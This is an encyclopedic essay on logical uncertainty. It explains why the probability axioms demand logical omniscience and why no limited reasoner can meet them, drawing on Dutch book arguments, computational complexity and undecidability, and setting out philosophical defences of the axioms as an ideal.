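# Probability for reasoners with limited computation: why the axioms fail and how they might be revised

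## Degrees of belief, the probability axioms and the demand to know all logic

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that a person could, in principle, settle by thinking alone. Someone who knows how to multiply can work out the product of two twenty-digit numbers, but does not know the product until the work is finished. The standard theory of rational belief, which treats confidence as a kind of probability, rules out such uncertainty because anyone who obeys the laws of probability is already certain of every logical truth. No limited reasoner, meaning a person or machine with bounded time, memory or computing power, is certain of all of them. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued about whether and how to change the theory.

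### Credences and the axioms

Belief comes in degrees. Hájek writes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that he is more confident that a coin will land heads than that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow, and more confident still that 2 + 2 = 4. Philosophers write a degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for certainty, and call it a credence. They usually interpret a person's credence in a statement as the price, in dollars, at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who values a ticket on heads at 50 cents has a credence of 0.5 in heads.

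Credences count as probabilities if they satisfy three axioms, which go back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's work of 1933:

1. No credence is negative.
2. Every logical truth has credence 1.
3. If A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

A logical truth is a sentence that holds however the world is, such as "it will rain or it will not". Writers differ slightly over the second axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists a weaker version, which covers only the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), and a stronger one, which covers every necessary truth, including "nothing is both red and green all over". Dice illustrate the third axiom. A fair die has one chance in six of showing a 5 and one in six of showing a 6, so it has one chance in three of showing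 either. Credences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms and incoherent otherwise.

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, provided B's probability is above 0. For a fair die, the probability of an even number given a number above three is 2/6 divided by 3/6, or 2/3. On the standard account, a person who learns B and nothing else should change their credence in each claim A to their earlier P(A | B).

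The theory extends to action by adding utilities, numbers that measure how much an outcome matters to the person. Money is a poor substitute for utility. Hájek notes that someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble for it at odds that would otherwise look bad. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the credence in each outcome times its utility. Suppose a walker has credence 0.3 in rain. A dry walk without an umbrella has utility 10, a soaking has utility 0, and a walk with the umbrella has utility 8 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and taking it has 8, so the walker should take it. Because expected utilities depend on credences, a restriction on credences also restricts what a rational person may do.

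### From the axioms to logical omniscience

A short derivation shows that the axioms require more than they seem to, even though the second mentions only logical truths. In the derivation, P(A) is the credence in A.

For any sentence A, "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so its credence is 1. A and not-A cannot both be true, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Since credences cannot be negative, none can exceed 1.

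Suppose that A implies B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so by the third axiom P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). No credence exceeds 1, so this sum is at most 1. Substituting 1 − P(B) for P(not-B) gives P(A) ≤ P(B), which means that a consequence must get at least as much credence as whatever implies it.

If A and B imply each other, the same argument in both directions gives P(A) = P(B), so equivalent sentences must get equal credence. A proof of a theorem uses finitely many premises, such as a few axioms of arithmetic, so someone who is certain of each premise must have credence 1 in their conjunction. Since the conjunction implies the theorem, the theorem must also get credence 1, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it.

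The derivation holds whenever A implies B, even if the reasoner has not noticed the implication. Philosophers call the resulting condition logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, tests this condition against the history of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, and it seems strange to call everyone irrational who doubted it in that time, or who was less sure of it than of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Some doubt might have been reasonable even after Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in public, since that proof contained an error. The rule about equivalent sentences faces a similar problem. The Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma are principles about infinite sets that are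 equivalent given the usual axioms of set theory. Before anyone had shown this, a careful mathematician could have found one of them more plausible than another.

Requiring a reasonable person to draw every immediate consequence of their beliefs, such as B from "A" and "if A then B", leads back to requiring logical omniscience. Many people who reject the demand for omniscience still accept this smaller one. Logicians have proof systems for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", in which chains of such simple steps lead to every consequence. As Dogramaci points out, a person who never fails at an easy step therefore ends up believing every first-order consequence of their beliefs.

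The axioms also have an odd result for learning. Let T be a theorem, so that a coherent reasoner has P(T) = 1 and P(not-T) = 0. For any A, the sentence "A and not-T" implies not-T and so has credence 0 as well. All of the credence in A therefore lies on "A and T", and P(A | T) = P(A). Learning a theorem changes nothing. A coherent reasoner can learn from a thermometer or a witness but never from a proof, whereas proofs change the minds of actual mathematicians all the time. (The British statistician I. J. Good's remedy was to let probabilities change through thought alone.)

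### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for accepting the axioms despite these results concerns bets. It comes from Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) and Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s. Suppose someone values a ticket that pays one dollar if a coin lands heads at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays one dollar if the same toss lands tails also at 60 cents. Their two credences add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1, because heads and tails exclude each other and one of them must happen. If an opponent sells this person both tickets at those prices, the person pays $1.20 and gets back $1 however the coin lands.

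| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on heads, bought for 60 cents | gains 40 cents | loses 60 cents |
| Ticket on tails, bought for 60 cents | loses 60 cents | gains 40 cents |
| Both together | loses 20 cents | loses 20 cents |

Each purchase is fair by the buyer's own credences, since 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, but together the purchases lose money whatever happens. A set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's credences but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. Prices that are too low also guarantee a loss. If the tickets are priced at 40 cents each, the opponent buys both for 80 cents and collects a dollar.

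The Dutch book theorem extends the point to every violation of the axioms. A person who prices a ticket at minus 5 cents would pay 5 cents to have someone else take it, and could only lose more if the ticket won. A person who prices a ticket on a logical truth at 70 cents would sell it at that price and then have to pay out a dollar. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse in 1955, that if betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs this converse because a guaranteed loss is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them avoids it. Hájek compares this to a rule whose breakers all eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule, since the people who keep it die too.

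According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. In the coin example, a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails together guarantee a dollar, yet the person with the 60-cent prices values that dollar at $1.20. The argument is weak as a warning about losing money, because few people meet a bookmaker bent on ruining them and anyone can decline to bet. It also assumes that a set of tickets is worth the sum of their separate values, which is not true for a person short of the bus fare.

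A ticket on a theorem is also certain to pay a dollar. But it may take centuries to discover that a sentence is a theorem, whereas anyone can see that heads and tails cover every case. Hájek therefore takes the argument's standard of rationality to be an ideal suited to logically omniscient agents rather than human beings. Whether a loss that the bettor could not foresee counts against the bettor remains in dispute.

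### A digit of pi and a mistaken prime

Good's example was the millionth digit of pi. Before doing the calculation, Good would put the probability that it is a 7 at 0.1, because there are ten digits and no evident reason to favour one of them. Most people asked to bet would say the same. The axioms allow only 0 or 1, because the definition of pi fixes the digit. Counting from the decimal point, the digit is a 1, so the coherent credence in a 7 is 0, and anyone who pays 10 cents for a ticket on 7 is sure to lose 10 cents. Yet a person who announced a credence of 0 without calculating would seem less reasonable than one who said 0.1.

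In 1644 the French friar and mathematician Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents n up to 257 for which he believed 2^n − 1 was prime. The list wrongly included 67. Mathematicians already knew that they could test a number by dividing it by each prime in turn, but 2^67 − 1 was too large for anyone at the time to test. Its smallest prime factor is 193,707,721, and more than ten million primes are smaller than that. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but could not find its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found them using tables of quadratic remainders, which are the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by the number under study. *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) describes the method. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society on October 31, 1903, Cole is said to have worked out 2^67 − 1 by hand on the blackboard,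 multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 to get the same number, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and sat down to applause without having spoken. Cole said the search had taken "three years of Sundays".

Arithmetic that Mersenne knew and accepted implies that 2^67 − 1 is composite, so by the axioms his credence in 1644 that it is prime should have been 0. Anyone who followed Lucas's later proof could be certain that the number had a factor, but the axioms also require certainty that 193,707,721 is a factor, and nobody had that certainty for another twenty-seven years.

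Mathematicians form opinions of this kind in their ordinary work. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, examines why mathematicians call an unproved statement likely or unlikely, and argues that they revise these judgments in a broadly Bayesian way, roughly following the rule for conditional probability. Gowers takes the judgments to be more about whether there is likely to be a reason for the statement than about whether it is true. That may well be what mathematicians have in mind, but the judgments still don't satisfy the axioms, because whether a proof exists is itself a mathematical question with a fixed answer.

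Ignorance of a consequence can feel just like ignorance of a fact. The ten possible values of the sixth decimal of pi seem much like ten balls in an urn. But someone has to draw a ball to learn its colour, whereas they can learn the digit without observing anything. Probability theory represents uncertainty about the ball by listing the possible states of the world and spreading credence over them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, explain why this fails for the digit. The sixth decimal of pi is 2 in every state, so a person must give 2 all their credence, however they spread it over the states.

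A reasoner also cannot keep mathematical doubts apart from factual ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues imagine a statistician who wants the probability that a point picked at random inside a circle falls within a square whose corners touch the circle. School geometry gives areas of 2r² for the square and πr² for the circle, so the probability is 2/π. A statistician who knows pi only as far as 3.14159 can tell that this lies between 0.636618 and 0.636621, but not whether 0.63662 dollars is a good price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the point lands in the square. Where the point lands is an ordinary matter of chance, but the statistician also doesn't know the exact value of their own credence, even though it follows from things they already know.

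### Savage's question

The American statistician Leonard Savage, a leading developer of the theory of personal probability, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He observed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage was willing to conclude that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable".

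Suppose the prize for naming the digit is ten dollars. With a credence of 0.1 in each digit, a guess is worth one dollar on average. Calculating first brings in the full ten dollars minus the cost of the work, so it is worth doing only if the work costs less than nine dollars. This reasoning is sensible, but it starts from ten incoherent credences. A coherent reasoner would have credence 1 in the right digit from the start and would never have a reason to calculate it. The theory therefore cannot describe the choice between guessing and calculating.

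In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a paper from the same year reprinted as Hacking (1988), Ian Hacking stresses that the difficulty concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. If the evidence entails a hypothesis, the theory requires as much confidence in the hypothesis as in the evidence. For the digit of pi there is a known procedure, but it takes too much work to be worth using, and Mersenne was in much the same position. Hacking adds the case in which the person who must decide has no known procedure for finding out whether the hypothesis follows, either because nobody has one or because that person has no access to it, and so could not comply with the theory even if the amount of work did not matter.

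Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by making it account for the effort of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox", as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". He added that if people should instead change how they try to use the theory, someone still had to explain how.

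## Why no limited reasoner can satisfy the axioms

Satisfying the axioms can take more computation than a reasoner can do, as in Savage's example of a bet on a digit of pi. A faster computer would ease this problem, which arises even in the simplest part of logic. Arithmetic adds a problem that no amount of speed or memory can remove. If a reasoner accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic, no computer program can supply coherent credences in all the sentences about whole numbers, or even come close.

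### The cost of coherence

A sentence of propositional logic is a tautology, or logical truth, if it is true under every assignment of true or false to its letters. A truth table checks this by listing each assignment in its own row. Each new letter doubles the number of rows, so a sentence with n letters needs 2^n rows.

| Letters | Rows | Time at a billion rows a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
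| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about a second |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10^18 | about 37 years |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |

A reasoner can satisfy all three axioms without working out which sentences are tautologies. It can pick a single row of the truth table, say the one in which every letter is false, and give 1 to the sentences that are true in that row and 0 to the rest. This takes almost no time, but it makes the reasoner completely certain about every question of fact on no evidence. A reasoner who leaves the facts open, and so gives every row some credence, has credence 1 in a sentence only if it is a tautology. To work out exactly which sentences get 1, that reasoner has to work out which are tautologies.

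Better methods than truth tables can skip a great many rows, but nobody has found one that is fast for every sentence. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Deciding whether some row makes a sentence true is in NP, because checking a given row is fast. A fast algorithm for this problem would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. A fast test for tautologies would do the same, since a sentence is a tautology exactly when no row makes its negation true. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, in which case no fast test for tautologies exists.

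A more modest reasoner might hold only a few credences and want to know whether they are coherent. Suppose the credences are 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B". That leaves 0.5 for A alone and 0.4 for B alone. With the 0.2 for both, these add up to 1.1, which is more than 1, so the credences are incoherent. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) gives the general test. For n sentences, it has one unknown for each subset, the credence that exactly those sentences are true. The stated credences are coherent if the unknowns can be given values that are never negative, add up to 1, reproduce the stated credences, and are 0 for every combination that logic rules out. Twenty sentences give more than a million unknowns, and the reasoner also has to know which combinations logic rules out.

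Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability when the sentences are propositional. It is hard even with a single credence. Credence 1 in a sentence is coherent only if some row of the truth table makes that sentence true, so a fast test for coherence would again give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

### Belief networks

A reasoner can avoid the test by constructing credences that are guaranteed to be coherent. A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of those influences. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any combination of values, so the network is coherent by construction. The remaining task is inference, which means calculating the probability of some variables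 given the observed values of others.

Inference in Bayesian networks is also hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, reviews the main results, beginning with Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Exact inference is this hard because a network can encode a logical sentence. Each letter of the sentence is represented by a fair coin, and further variables compute "and", "or" and "not" from the coins. The probability that the last variable is true is then the share of rows of the truth table in which the sentence is true, which is above 0 only if there is at least one such row.

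Approximate inference is NP-hard too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. To see why, take a sentence F with n letters and add another letter, y. Let G be true when y and F are both true, and also when y is false and all n original letters are true. If F is true in k rows of its truth table, then G is true in k + 1 rows of its own, and y is true in k of those. If each letter is independently true with probability 1/2, then P(y | G) = k/(k + 1), which is 0 if F is never true and at least 1/2 otherwise. An estimate within 0.2 of this value is therefore enough to tell whether F can be true.

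These hardness results are proved without relying on any conjecture, but the further claim that no fast algorithm exists assumes that P differs from NP. For randomized algorithms that are right only with high probability, Dagum and Luby's conclusion needs the stronger assumption that some problems in NP have no fast randomized solution, even one allowed to sometimes miss a correct "yes".

In 1997 Dagum and Luby also found a fast randomized method for networks in which no variable's probabilities change too drastically with the values of its influences. For each value of a variable, the largest probability it can have, divided by the smallest, must stay below a fixed power of the network's size. The method helps with noisy sensors and medical symptoms, but not with logic, which is deterministic. The probability of "A and B" is 1 when A and B are both true and 0 otherwise, so the ratio has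 no bound.

### Why arithmetic defeats every algorithm

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it and refutable if they prove its negation. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, no sentence is both, and Kurt Gödel showed that some are neither. A coherent reasoner who is certain of these axioms must give every theorem credence 1 and every refutable sentence credence 0.

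No algorithm can give high probabilities to all theorems and low probabilities to all refutable sentences, even if "high" means only above 2/3, "low" means only below 1/3, and all other sentences can get any probability. This doesn't follow simply from the fact that no algorithm can tell which sentences are theorems. A program can give probability 1 to every theorem by giving 1 to every sentence, but it is harder to keep the probabilities of refutable sentences low at the same time.

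The proof below adapts a short argument from Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. The logician Stephen Kleene gave essentially the same argument in a 1967 textbook.

1. Suppose that a program C takes any sentence of arithmetic, always finishes, and returns a credence that meets the demand.
2. Use C to write a program Q. Given the text of any yes-or-no program M, Q forms the sentence "M, when run on its own text, answers yes" and gets its credence from C. If the credence is above 1/2, Q answers no. Otherwise Q answers yes.
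3. If M, run on its own text, really does answer yes, then the record of the run can be turned into a proof, so the sentence is a theorem. Its credence is above 2/3, and Q answers no. If M answers no, the sentence is refutable for the same reason, its credence is below 1/3, and Q answers yes. Whenever M finishes, then, Q gives the opposite answer.
4. Now run Q on its own text. Q always finishes, because C does, so it must give the opposite of its own answer. That is impossible, so C cannot exist.

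0.51 and 0.49 would work as well as 2/3 and 1/3. If C existed, the sentences with credence above 1/2 would include every theorem and no refutable sentence. Logicians call two sets recursively inseparable when no algorithm can decide a set that contains all of one and none of the other. Smullyan proved that the theorems and refutable sentences of any consistent theory are recursively inseparable if the theory can define every set that an algorithm can decide.

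For any program C, the proof also produces a sentence on which C fails, namely the one about Q and its own text. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) uses the term "effectively inseparable" for pairs with this stronger kind of property, and gives the theorems and refutable sentences of Peano arithmetic as an example. Running Q settles the sentence, and this takes only slightly longer than running C once. Like the digit of pi, the sentence's truth value is the result of a finite calculation that the reasoner has not done.

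A reasoner cannot satisfy the axioms in arithmetic by being certain about everything, as it could in propositional logic by picking one row of the truth table. It would need a consistent verdict on every sentence of arithmetic, and the proof shows that no algorithm can supply these verdicts. The proof does assume that the algorithm must handle every sentence. For any finite list of sentences, a table of suitable credences exists and a program could look them up, but someone would still have to do the computation needed to fill in the table.

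### Putnam's two conditions

The search for computable credences has a history in inductive logic, which tries to describe learning from evidence by assigning probabilities to sentences. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began the programme with a very small language, which had names and simple predicates but no way to say "all" or "some". In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine two conditions that the philosopher and logician Hilary Putnam set for a more ambitious inductive logic. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible, since Putnam saw an inductive logic as a design for a machine that learns. Mercier and colleagues take the language of arithmetic as the minimum that science needs, and computability as the ideal form of access.

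The leading framework comes from Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir add empirical symbols to arithmetic, so that P(13) might mean that the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads. Possible worlds differ over the tosses but agree about the numbers. The main conditions on a probability are these:

1. A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1.
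2. If two sentences are never true together, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities.
3. The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it.

The third is the Gaifman condition. It seems harmless because if some number has a property, counting should eventually reach it.

Because all the worlds agree about arithmetic, every arithmetical truth gets probability 1, even if it has no proof. This demands more than logical omniscience. It also means that no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. If one could, a formula for "has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic does this. Since every computable function can be defined in arithmetic, the probabilities are not computable.

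Gaifman and Snir knew this, so they measured the complexity of a probability only by its values on elementary empirical sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads and toss 14 does not". These values determine all the others, and they are easy to calculate for independent tosses with a computable chance of heads. Mercier and colleagues object that this restriction removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language. The objection is strong here because someone who wants a credence in an unproved statement cannot take the mathematics for granted, as a statistician who cares only about the coin reasonably can.

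Even for the empirical part, computable probabilities have a drawback that Gaifman and Snir call dogmatism. A reasoner who gives probability 0 to a hypothesis that could be true will never believe it, whatever the evidence. They prove that making a probability less dogmatic, so that it gives positive values to wider classes of consistent sentences, requires making it more complex.

Hutter and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that treats the colour of each raven like a separate toss of a fair coin. However many black ravens it sees, the probability it gives to the next one being black stays at 1/2, and it remains certain that some raven is not black. They construct a probability that instead approaches certainty that all ravens are black as the black ones accumulate. But their construction requires knowing which sentences are true in at least one suitable model, which no algorithm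 can always determine. They call the agent that would use it "fictitious" and leave the problem of approximating it open.

### From truth to provability

Mercier and colleagues show that weakening the first two conditions to admit every model of Peano arithmetic achieves nothing as long as the Gaifman condition stays. The original conditions refer to worlds with the same numbers, whereas some of these models contain extra "numbers" that nobody could reach by counting up from 0. Suppose it is true that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each particular number passes a test that anyone can carry out, so for every n, Peano arithmetic proves that there is no counterexample from 0 to n, and the probability of one in that range is 0. By the Gaifman condition, the probability that a counterexample exists is 0, so this claim about primes has probability 1, whether or not anyone could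 prove it.

The same reasoning applies to sentences with more layers of "all" and "some", one layer at a time, until every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. The probabilities then match arithmetical truth, which no formula defines. Dropping only the Gaifman condition doesn't help either. Mercier and colleagues prove that it follows from the other two conditions whenever every world contains only things that have names in the language, as Gaifman and Snir's worlds do.

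They therefore use a weaker definition, based on proof instead of truth. A sentence has probability 1 if the axioms prove it, and the probabilities of two sentences add if the axioms prove that the sentences exclude each other. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove may have probabilities between 0 and 1. These probabilities are still coherent and still require certainty about every theorem, but some of them can now be defined in arithmetic.

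We can construct probabilities that satisfy the probability axioms by going through a list of all the sentences. We accept each sentence unless the theory's axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case we accept its negation. Every accepted sentence then gets probability 1, and every other sentence gets 0. No algorithm can finish this in one pass, because it may search forever for a refutation that does not exist. But a program can accept sentences provisionally, keep looking for contradictions, and revise its list when it finds one. It changes its verdict on each sentence only finitely many times, so every verdict eventually settles.

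A reasoner that assigns only 0s and 1s has nothing to learn, so Mercier and colleagues average several lists of 0s and 1s that start from different empirical assumptions. If one list assumes heads, another assumes tails and each has a weight of 1/2, seeing the coin land changes the probabilities. But it also rules out one of the two lists, which leaves the reasoner certain about everything. Averaging more lists leaves more questions open after the coin lands.

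### Why a limit is not enough

Values like these are computable in the limit, which means that a program can print a series of estimates for each sentence that converges to the right value. Mercier and colleagues prove that, under the definition by provability, no program can give every sentence a series of estimates that only rises towards the value, which would make each estimate a guaranteed minimum. If a program could do this, it could produce rising minimums for both A and not-A. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the minimum for not-A from 1 gives a maximum for A. The minimum and maximum would converge, so the program could calculate the probability of A as precisely as anyone liked, which the proof about 2/3 and 1/3 rules out.

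Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, distinguishes values that are computable only in the limit from numbers like pi. Calculations of both approach the result without ever reaching it. But someone who has calculated pi as far as 3.1415 knows that it lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and each new digit narrows the range tenfold. An estimate of a value that is computable only in the limit comes with no such range. After a billion steps, the estimate may be 0.9 when the true value is 0. No general method can calculate the error, because such a method would make the values computable.

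Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians also rely on long-run results. But good statisticians trust such a result on a finite sample only when they know that convergence is reasonably quick, and here no rate is available. The conditional probabilities that a reasoner would use for learning have the same defect, since each is the ratio of two such values. Mercier and colleagues conclude that, for finite beings, any shortfall here is as bad as a large one.

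Convergence also does not constrain the early estimates. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, observe that a procedure could give a theorem arbitrary values until it found a proof, switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Such a procedure could have kept "2^67 − 1 is prime" at 0.99 until it found a factor, then dropped it to 0. The final value would have been right, but the earlier estimate would have misled anyone who relied on it before the factor was found. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also require the estimates to eventually reflect any pattern among theorems that a fast algorithm can identify. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the prices of logical inductors are coherent in the limit, and these prices have further guarantees of this sort.

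Requiring a reasoner to believe more truths in the limit can make it disbelieve others. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed this in 2013 for computable procedures that approach certainty of any true claim about all numbers as they check more cases. If such a procedure also meets some other plausible conditions, it will disbelieve true sentences one level more complex, of the form "for every number there is another such that …". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *New report* (2014).

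### Computability and "ought implies can"

Whether these limits matter for rationality depends on whether a standard of rationality must be one that somebody can meet. Lopez-Wild describes a recent dispute on this point. Jennifer Carr defends theories of ideal reasoners, partly because anyone who fits a theory to real abilities has to decide which failings to excuse. Under most such theories, a small memory is an excuse but a bias is not, and Carr thinks only convention explains the difference. David Thorstad replies that the fixed features of a mind, such as working memory capacity, provide a principled place to draw the line, and accepts that what is rational will then vary from person to person.

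Lopez-Wild proposes a middle course called computable Bayesian epistemology. It ignores differences in speed and memory and assumes only that a reasoner can do nothing that a computer program could not do in principle. If no program can follow a rule, the rule does not bind any real reasoner, because "ought" implies "can". Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute the probabilities for a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 although some number is certain to win. Bruno de Finetti thought that a rational person could believe in such a lottery. Suppose a program reads a description of a set of numbers piece by piece, and the part it has read shows only that the set contains the first million. The set may contain every number, and so have probability 1, or only that million, and so have probability 0. The program must give an estimate after reading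 a finite part of the description, and the rest can always make that estimate badly wrong. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy showed in 2019 that updating on evidence by conditional probability is not always computable either.

If Lopez-Wild's principle is right, no real reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic can have a duty to be coherent over all the sentences of arithmetic. Carr would deny that the principle applies to ideal standards, so the mathematics alone does not settle whether coherence is required. The principle is also a weak test of the probability axioms, because it counts even a truth table with a hundred letters as something a reasoner can complete.

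## The view that the axioms stand and limited reasoners fall short of them

Many philosophers think a standard of rationality can be correct even if nobody can meet it. They keep the probability axioms, including the demand for logical omniscience, and accept that everyone is to some degree irrational. Most Bayesians take this position. William Talbott wrote in 2008 that most of them treat logical omniscience as an ideal that human beings can only approximate. The fullest defences are in David Christensen's book *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) and Smithies's *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015).

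Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* lists behaviour that makes people doubt the standard theory. Someone says they don't know the 12th digit of pi, complains about getting the wrong change after miscounting it, or makes a stupid move at chess. Christensen and Smithies can accept all this, because their theory concerns how people ought to reason. But they have to explain why rationality requires knowledge of logic when it doesn't require knowledge of everything else.

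### Two hikers and a chess player

The philosopher Richard Foley raised this question in 1993. Knowing all of logic may be an ideal that people can approach to varying degrees, but so is knowing all the facts, and nobody calls a person irrational for not knowing where a stranger parked.

Christensen answers with an example of two hikers, Kelly and Cherry, who both know that anyone near a grizzly bear cub is in danger. Kelly also knows that she is near a cub, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry doesn't conclude that Kelly is in danger either, because Cherry doesn't know about the cub. Kelly has reasoned badly, whereas Cherry merely lacks information. Christensen argues that removing every mistake of Kelly's kind would lead to logical omniscience, though it would still leave Cherry ignorant of the cub.

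Smithies adds a case based on Descartes's evil demon. A demon who feeds someone false sensory experiences can leave them badly mistaken about the world but still perfectly rational. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true, the victim becomes less rational. This is persuasive for elementary logic, but it doesn't settle whether it is irrational to doubt a theorem that nobody has proved. Smithies grants that such doubt is often reasonable by ordinary standards, and claims only that it falls short of the ideal.

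Christensen uses chess to show that an ideal can be out of reach. Not even the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays perfectly, yet we easily understand how he falls short. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to make some move, whereas a believer can have no opinion about a hard theorem. That is fair for theorems that nobody has raised, but a person who must price a bet on the millionth digit of pi has to choose a number, just as the player has to choose a move.

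The comparison with chess has another weakness. Under perfect play every position is won, drawn or lost, and the theory of perfect play does not cover the judgment that one unclear position is more promising than another. A player who cannot search to the end of the game still has to make such judgments. The axioms similarly do not allow a credence of 0.1 that an uncomputed digit is 7.

Smithies also argues against the principle that "ought" implies "can". People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. They may be unable to give up the belief, but it is still irrational. In another example, which Smithies borrows from Richard Feldman, a juggler ought to keep the balls in the air even if this particular juggler can't. Smithies therefore distinguishes two uses of "ought". One describes what it takes to meet a standard, whoever is trying to meet it,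 and here, in Christensen's words, "we need not grade on effort". The other concerns what we can fairly blame people for, which depends on what they are able to do. Smithies holds that people ought to be logically omniscient only in the first sense, so they are not to blame for falling short.

### Levi's commitments

The American philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished a person's commitments from their performance. He held that fully believing something is rather like taking a vow. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to everything that follows from them, and the probability axioms are conditions on commitments of this sort. A person's performance is what they actually think, say and bet, and it nearly always falls short of their commitments. They then have a duty to do better where they can, through lessons in logic, therapy if the trouble is emotional, or aids such as pencil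 and paper or a computer.

Levi's view fits Mersenne's case rather well. By accepting ordinary arithmetic, Mersenne committed himself to 2^67 − 1 being composite, and he failed to honour that commitment when he listed the number as prime. Lucas and Cole helped people meet a commitment they already had. Levi can also explain how mathematicians learn from proofs, even though a coherent reasoner cannot learn from them. The axioms describe only the mathematicians' commitments, and a proof improves their performance.

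But the distinction is little help to someone who hasn't finished the calculation. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of the millionth digit of pi, and another has a credence of 0.9 that the digit is 7, for no reason. They have the same commitment and both fail to fulfil it. The first person seems much more sensible, but the axioms, read as conditions on commitment, don't explain why.

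### The argument from easy steps

Kelly needed only one easy step of reasoning to see that she was in danger, but chains of such steps lead to logical omniscience. Christensen and Smithies both treat logical omniscience as the limit of the kind of care Kelly failed to take.

The argument can be made exact for credences. Suppose a proof goes from an axiom to a theorem in a hundred lines, each an obvious consequence of the one before, and a person has credence 1 in the axiom but 0.5 in the theorem. If this person has a credence in every line, then they must give some line less credence than the line it obviously follows from, which is the same kind of mistake Kelly makes.

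A reasoner can escape this argument by lacking any credence in some of the lines, as is normal before anyone has found the proof. In 1700 nobody had a credence in the middle lines of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody had thought of them. So the argument needs the further premise that a rational person would have thought of those lines.

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) gives a reason to deny that people fall short whenever they fail to believe something their beliefs imply. Harman held that good thinkers avoid cluttering their minds. "Birds fly" implies in one easy step that birds fly or the moon is cheese. Since any other sentence could replace the one about the moon, a person who drew every such conclusion would never get past their first belief. Harman made an exception, which people often forget, for claims that someone has an interest in or ought to have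 an interest in. If they recognize that such a claim follows from what they believe, they must believe it.

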